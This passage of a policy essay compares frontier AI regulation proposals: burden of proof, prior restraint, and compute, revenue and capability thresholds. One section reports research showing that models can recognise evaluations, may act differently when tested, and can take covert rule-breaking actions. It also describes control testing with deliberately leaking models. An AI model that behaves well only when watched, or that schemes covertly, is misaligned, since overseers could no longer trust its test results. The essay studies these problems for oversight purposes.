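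American drug law puts almost all the burden of proof on the company. The company pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a drug if it lacks "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. The agency must also refuse if the company has not done adequate safety tests, so missing evidence counts against the company. The Voting Rights Act once put a similar burden on certain states and counties that wanted to change their election rules.

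The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials before approving a drug. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective, the chance that both do is about 1 in 1,600. An AI developer can't make a similar calculation, because nobody knows the error rate of a test for whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

| Rule | Who supplies the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | What they must show | If nobody decides in time |
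|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The company | The company | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works, and adequate safety tests | The drug stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The Commerce Secretary | The government | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | The provisional order lapses |
| Anthropic's June proposal, in its narrowest form | The developer and an independent evaluator | The government, unless required evidence is missing | One of four listed violations | The model stays available |

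#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's list of definitions does not include "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor temporarily, and define it as "information sufficient to support the reasonable belief" that something happened. This is a lower standard than "more likely than not", which the same rules require for a longer ban. If courts read the bill the same way, a 30% chance that a model is dangerous might be enough to meet the standard.

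The Secretary would also have to prove only that the model poses a risk, not that it will cause harm. A 30% chance that a model could help someone kill more than 50 people is arguably what the bill calls a "foreseeable and material risk", even though the model is probably harmless. The Secretary would still have to show that the risk was present or impending. But lawmakers can make the government's job much easier by changing what it has to prove, even if they keep the same standard of proof.

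Outside emergencies, the licensed bodies that assess the largest developers would apply a different test. Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer has reduced risk enough when a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For example, a model with $20 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would pass, because the expected harm is $10 billion. If the chance of harm were 3%, the expected harm would be $30 billion and the model would fail.

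This test allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one, which may be reasonable. Its treatment of safeguards is harder to defend. If a $100 million safeguard would halve the $10 billion risk, the developer could skip it and still pass, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would compare the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count or how sure the assessor has to be.

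Assessors would have a reason to be cautious, because they would lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had recommended a good enough fix and the developer had failed to make it. But victims could sue them only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts normally use.

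Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

#### Anthropic's proposal

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways to stop an agency from misusing a power to block models. Under the option it called "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if it found one of these violations:

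- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

A developer would lose if it withheld evidence, but would win if it supplied everything and the result was inconclusive. This protects companies from an official who dislikes them. But government testers could not act if they found a danger that the evaluator had missed. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by suggesting that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. It also suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient.

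Under Anthropic's October draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

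Senators discussing a bill in September considered letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary could also have sent government auditors to test their products. Most cases would have depended on the meaning of "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

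### When the authority misses its deadline

These rules matter less if the authority never reaches a decision. Before 1962, an American drug company's application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period, which it could do up to 180 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. Since 1962, an application has taken effect only if the FDA approves it.

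American chemicals law changed in the same direction. Under a 1976 law, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency intervened. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before a company could start making it.

The American AI Security Act, with its exception for missed deadlines, is closer to the older laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order stops binding the developer if the government delays until it expires. But if the Secretary misses the 14-day deadline to answer a request to lift the order, it stays in force until then.

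What happens when the authority misses its deadline affects whether developers want it to work well. If the application is then refused by default, developers have a reason to lobby for a large and competent staff, whereas if it is approved by default, they benefit from an understaffed authority. Lawmakers could also choose something in between, such as letting a developer whose decision is overdue offer the model from its own servers but not publish the weights.

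### Safety cases

A regulator can set no pass mark and instead ask the developer for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The developer has to supply the evidence and persuade the regulator, which checks the argument for flaws.

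*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four types of argument an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. If it might be able to, the developer can argue that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would not try. The fourth, for systems much more capable than people, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

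A case based on inability might begin by listing the ways a model could help an attacker, such as finding a flaw in a power company's software or writing the code to exploit it. The developer would then choose a test for each one, show that the model failed, and show that the testers had tried hard enough to make the model succeed. If the regulator can think of a way that is missing from the list, the argument fails, however good the tests were.

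*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) works through a case based on safeguards, in which a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI agent working inside the company won't leak data. A team of testers builds versions of the model that deliberately try to leak data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The developer must then show that the testers tried hard enough, that the safeguards will work as well in real use as they did in testing, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

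Companies can also write safety cases badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people writing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. AI developers who want to release a model will be tempted to make the same assumption about it. Anthropic's June framework would require something close to a safety case every six months and would have an outside evaluator publish a review of the reasoning.

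### What tests cannot prove

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and tests are better at showing danger than safety. A working cyberattack proves that the model can write one, but if the model fails, the testers may have used poor instructions or the wrong tools, and someone else might get it to succeed a month after release.

Rare failures are also hard to find. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. But a popular model might handle 100 million requests a day, and a failure rate just under that limit would produce nearly 100,000 failures each day. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million with the same confidence would take about 300 million trials without a failure, and they would all have to resemble real use.

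Models can also recognise some tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The model's ability to tell them apart when asked does not show that it behaved differently in tests.

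There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and they found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

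By 2026 this problem was affecting reviews of new models. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo did not give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

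In the earlier example, suppose the dangerous models recognise some of the tests and behave well during them, so that testing catches only 50% of these models instead of 80%. The chance that a passing model is safe would then fall from 98.8% to 97.2%. The authority would still think that testing caught 80% of dangerous models.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, keep them secret or look inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal signals connected with recognising a test, and the model sometimes behaved worse. These methods help, but they depend on access that only the developer can give. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that as models became more powerful, "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

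A developer that had to prove its model safe to a very high standard would therefore usually fail. Some supporters of strict rules would accept that result, while others would want a lower standard, at least until the tests improve.

### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, may prevent Congress from putting the burden of proof on developers. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires approval first could be a prior restraint.

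The leading case on licensing schemes is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland agreed that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and said that film censorship needed procedural safeguards. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it. The court must then decide quickly.

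A drug-style law for AI would fail these requirements, because the developer would bear the burden of proof and government silence would not count as approval. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would do better, because the government bears the burden at the hearing and its orders expire. But a provisional order could last 45 days before any judge reviewed it, and the developer would then have to sue. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days after a seizure to start court proceedings, which then had to finish within 60 days. Anthropic's October draft comes closest to *Freedman*, because officials would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model.

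Lawyers disagree about whether the *Freedman* rules apply to AI models at all. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because they lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. But the court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although two other appeals courts later agreed that the First Amendment protects code.

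The argument that code is speech is weaker for model weights than for Bernstein's program. The panel emphasised that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it limited its ruling to source code. Nobody can read billions of weights that way. Developers could instead argue that a model's outputs are speech and that users have a right to receive them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge said in 2025 that she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

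Supporters of approval have a second reply, which works even if code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Congress could similarly say that an approval law targets a model's ability to break into computers. In a 2002 case about permits for events in a Chicago park, the Supreme Court also held that licensing rules that don't depend on the content of speech do not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. Such rules still need clear standards, which a compulsory version of the White House's unpublished framework would probably lack.

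This reply works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model helps someone make a pathogen mainly by explaining how, and a rule against such explanations depends on their content. The government would then probably have to show a specific and very serious danger. It did so once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar information.

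Developers also have a right to fair procedures under the Fifth Amendment, whether or not their models are speech. LawAI argues that Congress should act soon because officials now rely on powers that nobody designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company". A new law could provide those procedures and still leave the courts to decide whether the law restricts speech.

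## Coverage by computing power, revenue and spending

Almost every frontier AI law and bill defines which developers it covers by numbers such as the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue or its spending on AI. CSIS found that existing frameworks overlap on much of what developers should do but differ on what to govern. The terms for the models also vary. The European Union regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", President Biden's officials wrote about "dual-use foundation models", and many researchers say "frontier models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these terms are not synonyms, although they are all attempts to describe the most advanced systems.

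The most common American threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more computing power than this. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislators kept the 10^26 threshold but not the one for biological models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research had found that models above 10^26 were especially likely to be dangerous. The supporters of SB 1047 chose 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

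A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of a word), times the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token and is trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million.

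### The formulas

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA, has nearly the same definitions as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also meet a revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act adds a third tier and a spending test.

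In the table, *C* is the training compute of the developer's largest general-purpose model, *R* is revenue and *S* is spending on AI development.

| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | *C* > 10^25 |
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier developer | *C* > 10^26 |
| California, New York and Illinois: large frontier developer | *C* > 10^26 AND *R* > $500 million in the previous calendar year |
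| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | *C* > 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | *C* > 10^26 AND *R* > $50 million AND *S* ≥ $1 billion, both over the past 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | *C* > 10^26 AND *R* > $5 billion AND *S* ≥ $10 billion, both over the past 36 months |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | *C* > 10^25 AND (*R* from AI > $500 million a year OR *S* > $1 billion a year) |
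| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | *S* > $1 billion last year OR planned *S* > $1 billion this year |

The EU test creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. None of the American formulas has either exception.

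The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on computing power and money, not on tested ability, as the table shows. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) nevertheless describes the Act as setting obligations "according to what a system can do".

### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies all offer their models in Europe and in the three states, and their finances have been steady for three years.

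- A giant has a 5 × 10^26 model, $20 billion in yearly revenue and $30 billion in yearly AI spending.
- A laboratory has a 2 × 10^26 model and spends $2 billion a year, but has no revenue.
- A mid-sized firm has an 8 × 10^25 model, $700 million in yearly revenue, all from AI, and $400 million in yearly AI spending.

| Rule | Giant | Laboratory | Mid-sized firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
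| The three state laws | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

All the rules cover the largest company. They differ on whether they cover the other two, and much of the difference depends on whether the drafters joined the thresholds with "and" or "or".

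Each condition joined by "and" can only remove developers from coverage. The laboratory has spent $6 billion in 36 months, six times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large frontier developer, but it doesn't qualify because the bill also requires revenue and the laboratory has none. If the bill required either revenue or spending, the laboratory would qualify.

Adding a condition with "or" can only widen a law's coverage. If the state laws covered any company with either a model trained with 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, they would cover the mid-sized firm but also every large supermarket chain, which is why nobody proposes joining every test with "or".

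Anthropic's proposal covers developers that have a large model and also meet either the revenue or the spending condition. If the test were instead (large model AND revenue) OR spending, it would also cover a company that spent $1.5 billion a year on self-driving cars and had never trained a large general-purpose model.

Such a laboratory is plausible. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. In California, a developer like this would have to publish basic facts about each model it released and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. A company that doesn't release its best model is especially likely to have no revenue, so the revenue test exempts some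 of the companies whose internal use is hardest for outsiders to see.

Such a company must still report incidents, but the civil penalties in California's and New York's laws apply only to large frontier developers, so neither state could use them to fine the company for failing to report.

An earlier version of the federal bill would have excluded the laboratory entirely. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft required more than $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier. The July version applies that test one tier higher.

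### Which revenue, whose spending and over what period

The $50 million test is easy to meet, since it requires an average of only $1.4 million a month over three years. It also applies quickly, because the FRONTIER Act repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. Suppose a developer that already meets the compute and spending tests starts selling access to its model on 1 January 2027 and earns $60 million a month. It would become a large frontier developer under the bill on 1 February. California would treat it as large from 1 January 2028, eleven months later, based on its 2027 revenue of $720 million.

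The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count revenue from any source, while Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. A car maker that earned $50 billion from cars and trained one model using 2 × 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer in California. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would be covered only if it earned enough from AI or spent enough on AI research. Counting only AI revenue avoids treating a car maker like an AI company, but it requires a definition of AI revenue. A hedge fund that traded with its own model might argue that its profits came from trading rather than AI.

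Each of these laws adds in the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so that a large company's small subsidiary does not count as a small company. California defines affiliates as companies that control one another or share an owner, "directly or indirectly". The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives mentions only control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent company that directly owned a laboratory would not be its affiliate. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but it could let a rich parent's laboratory avoid the higher tiers until Congress or a court corrected it.

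Under the same bill, AI spending includes money spent on security and evaluation. A developer with $9.9 billion of AI spending over three years could enter the top tier by spending another $100 million on safety tests. However, few companies will be that close to the limit, and excluding safety work would give companies a reason to relabel other research as safety.

### Efficiency and the shrinking meaning of a threshold

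For several years, a model's training compute predicted its ability fairly well. Caputo (2025) explained that regulators could track the companies buying the most computing power and roughly predict how capable their next models would be. He also warned that progress through more training compute seemed to be ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue.

One problem with compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. By then, a developer could release a model with the same abilities in California without counting as a frontier developer. About five weeks later, the required compute would also fall below the EU's threshold.

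Researchers disagree about how quickly efficiency is improving. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year.

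| Assumption | Gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Illustration above | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

The slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of more than eight after two years. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, falls at the same speed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in very large models, and that small models have improved far more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, a fixed threshold might remain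 somewhat more effective against small developers than the table suggests.

A fixed threshold also gradually covers more companies that are far behind the frontier. Suppose the leading developer uses 5 × 10^26 operations today and quadruples that each year, while a smaller company always uses a fiftieth as much. The smaller company uses 10^25 now and will use 1.6 × 10^26 in two years, so it will cross the American threshold without having gained on the leader. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few experts would then spread their attention across too many companies. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering ordinary ones, and neither raising nor lowering it would fix both problems.

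### What else training compute leaves out

In September 2024, weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

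Their criticism of compute thresholds applies partly to one way of counting, because they use "training compute" to mean the computation before reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act include those stages in the total. In 2025, industry observers thought the late stages used 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to rise. Including them makes the count more complete but doesn't make it a reliable predictor of a model's abilities, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for training on internet text.

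#### Computation at use

None of the formulas counts the computation a model uses after training. A reasoning model usually does better with more time to think, and a developer can also divide a task among many copies. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the effect of reasoning to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Brown was describing his own company's method, but even a much smaller effect would matter. A hundred small models, each under the threshold, could be more dangerous working together than one large model.

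Lawmakers could not simply add this computation to the total. A model that uses 200 billion parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. A popular service running such a model at a trillion tokens a day would use 10^26 operations in 250 days. The total would then mostly reflect how many customers a model had, and a developer could not know before release whether the law would apply.

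#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 2 × 10^25. The teacher uses 200 billion parameters and wrote 10 trillion tokens for the student to learn from, which took another 4 × 10^24. There are three defensible totals for the student:

| What counts | Total |
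|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^25 |
| Its training and the teacher's writing | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Its training, the teacher's writing and the teacher's training | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The student is a frontier model only under the last of these. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't mention teachers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including teacher models in the count, as the European Commission does. It also recommends counting repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, because leaving them out would make the rules easier to game.

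Counting the compute used to train the teacher makes sense if the aim is to estimate the student's abilities, since the student inherits some of them from the teacher. This approach is harder on a start-up that rents access to a large company's model, because the start-up may not know how much compute the company used and so could not work out whether the law covered it.

#### Fine-tuning another company's model

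A company can also download an open-weight model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act add the computing power used in the original training to that used in any later modification. If the original training took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a start-up that adds 10^22 therefore has a frontier model, although it did less than a ten-thousandth of the training.

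California and New York do not treat the start-up as a frontier developer, because their definitions require the company itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power. The definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act are less clear. They refer to a developer that trains a frontier model "using" enough computing power, and a court might or might not count computing power that someone else supplied.

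The stricter wording also has a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but under a literal reading of California's law neither company is a frontier developer because neither used 10^26 operations itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company would generally count as a developer in its own right if its modification used more than a third of the original compute, but in this example it used 22%.

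### Who can change the thresholds

Since any fixed number will go out of date, most of these laws provide for revising it. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders could verify the result. Crude measures meet these criteria more easily. Anyone can check a public company's revenue, while a better estimate of danger would probably be harder to calculate and verify.

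New York's regulator can recommend changes in its yearly reports starting in 2028, and the Illinois agency can do so in its reports starting in 2029. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security raise the numbers by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and decide whether to raise them. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists this one-way rule among the bill's features.

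The rule fits badly with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose thresholds that include the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more ordinary companies can cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can build a dangerous model with less compute. The Under Secretary could only raise it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to a ninth between one review and the next. If officials then decided that 10^25 was dangerous, they could only ask Congress for a new law.

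The compute threshold also limits the emergency power to suspend a model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model as one above the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore could not present an "imminent catastrophic risk" under the bill, and the emergency power in section 8 would not apply to it, even if testers had just seen it break into a power grid. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 to reduce paperwork for ordinary companies, the emergency power would also stop applying to models between 10^26 and 10^27.

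There is still a reasonable case for a one-way rule. Officials could not change their minds and extend the law to a start-up or university, and a hostile administration could not lower the threshold to reach a company it disliked. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte as saying the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". But Congress could protect small companies with the revenue and spending tests alone and let officials move the compute threshold in both directions. It could also keep the threshold for reports and audits but remove it for emergencies, when the government would have to prove the danger anyway.

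### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by making the company's spending the main test. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI last year, or plans to spend that much this year. They present the figure as an illustration, and also mention spending on computing alone as a possible test.

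Their practical argument is that companies change more slowly than models. In 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. Legislators without technical training can more easily understand which companies spend billions on AI than how developers divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as when one can act on its own and the other contains unpublished information about biological weapons. A law that applied only to models above a threshold might not cover any of these dangers.

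They think a frontier AI system is more like a bank account than a drug, because its safety depends on constant monitoring by the developer. Reviewing each product works for drugs because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The comparison with banking is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer can't control the weights once it has published them.

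A law can combine both approaches, as California's does. The size of a model decides whether the law applies, but the duties include company-wide matters such as security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

#### Replies to the company-based approach

One objection is that companies could divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that any such attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

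Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to the objection that a small company might build a dangerous model, which was also one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law for large companies would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because the newest dangers would appear there first. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

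The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model, V3, at low cost and released it in December 2024. The training used 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, and reported that V3 performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. Nobody has shown that V3 was dangerous, but it would have fallen below every compute threshold in the table, and a company could train a similar model while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

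A spending test can also cover a company that spends $1 billion a year but produces mediocre models, and more companies like that will meet the threshold as AI grows more expensive. Covering them does little harm if the law only requires published reports, but much more if every covered company has to wait for permission before each release.

A test based on a company's spending works for reporting but is harder to use for prior approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that their approach removes the need to define a "new model", because a covered company could report at regular intervals on everything it was building. But an authority that approves releases has to know which ones need its approval, and a company's spending doesn't show whether an update fixes a bug or gives a model a new ability to attack power grids. A spending test could still determine which companies' models the authority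 looks at, but the law would need a second test to choose among those models. Anthropic suggests that it may eventually make sense to base a test on what a model can do.

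## Coverage by tested capability

A *capability threshold* covers any model that does well enough on tests of a dangerous capability, whatever the model cost to train. The drawback is that capability is much harder to measure than compute or revenue.

### From a danger to a threshold

An authority worried about cyberattacks has to narrow this concern to something it can test, such as finding flaws in software, and then choose the tasks. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, uses 1,829 flaws that had already been published, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call *elicitation*. They might switch off the model's safeguards, give it hacking tools and let it attempt each task many times. Finally, the authority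 sets a threshold and classifies the model.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 89.6% of the known flaws in the test. Its Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with safeguards disabled. A threshold of 85% would cover Mythos 5.2 but not Opus 5.5. The test has so many tasks that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the threshold would be arbitrary unless officials knew how scores relate to real attacks. Finding a known flaw is different from breaking into a company. Models that find flaws can also be used for defense, and Mozilla uses Mythos models to make its Firefox browser safer.

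The authority also has to decide which version of a model to test. Fable 5.2, the public version, shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests, which the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Officials who tested the public version would therefore partly be measuring Opus 4.8. Their result would fairly indicate what an ordinary customer can do, but not what a thief could do with the stolen weights. The authority would do better to decide coverage by testing the underlying model without safeguards, and to consider the safeguards when deciding whether to approve the release.

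### Who sets the thresholds now

The United States and the European Union both have rules that depend partly on a model's capabilities, and some developers have set danger levels for their own models. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would add another set of thresholds. None of these requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

| Rule | Dangers | Who decides that a model is covered | What follows |
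|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattack | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" of any kind | The European Commission | The developer must assess and reduce the risks |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, theft of weights, automated AI research | The Commerce Secretary | The developer must report incidents and dangerous abilities within seven days |
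| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels | Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards |

#### The federal benchmark

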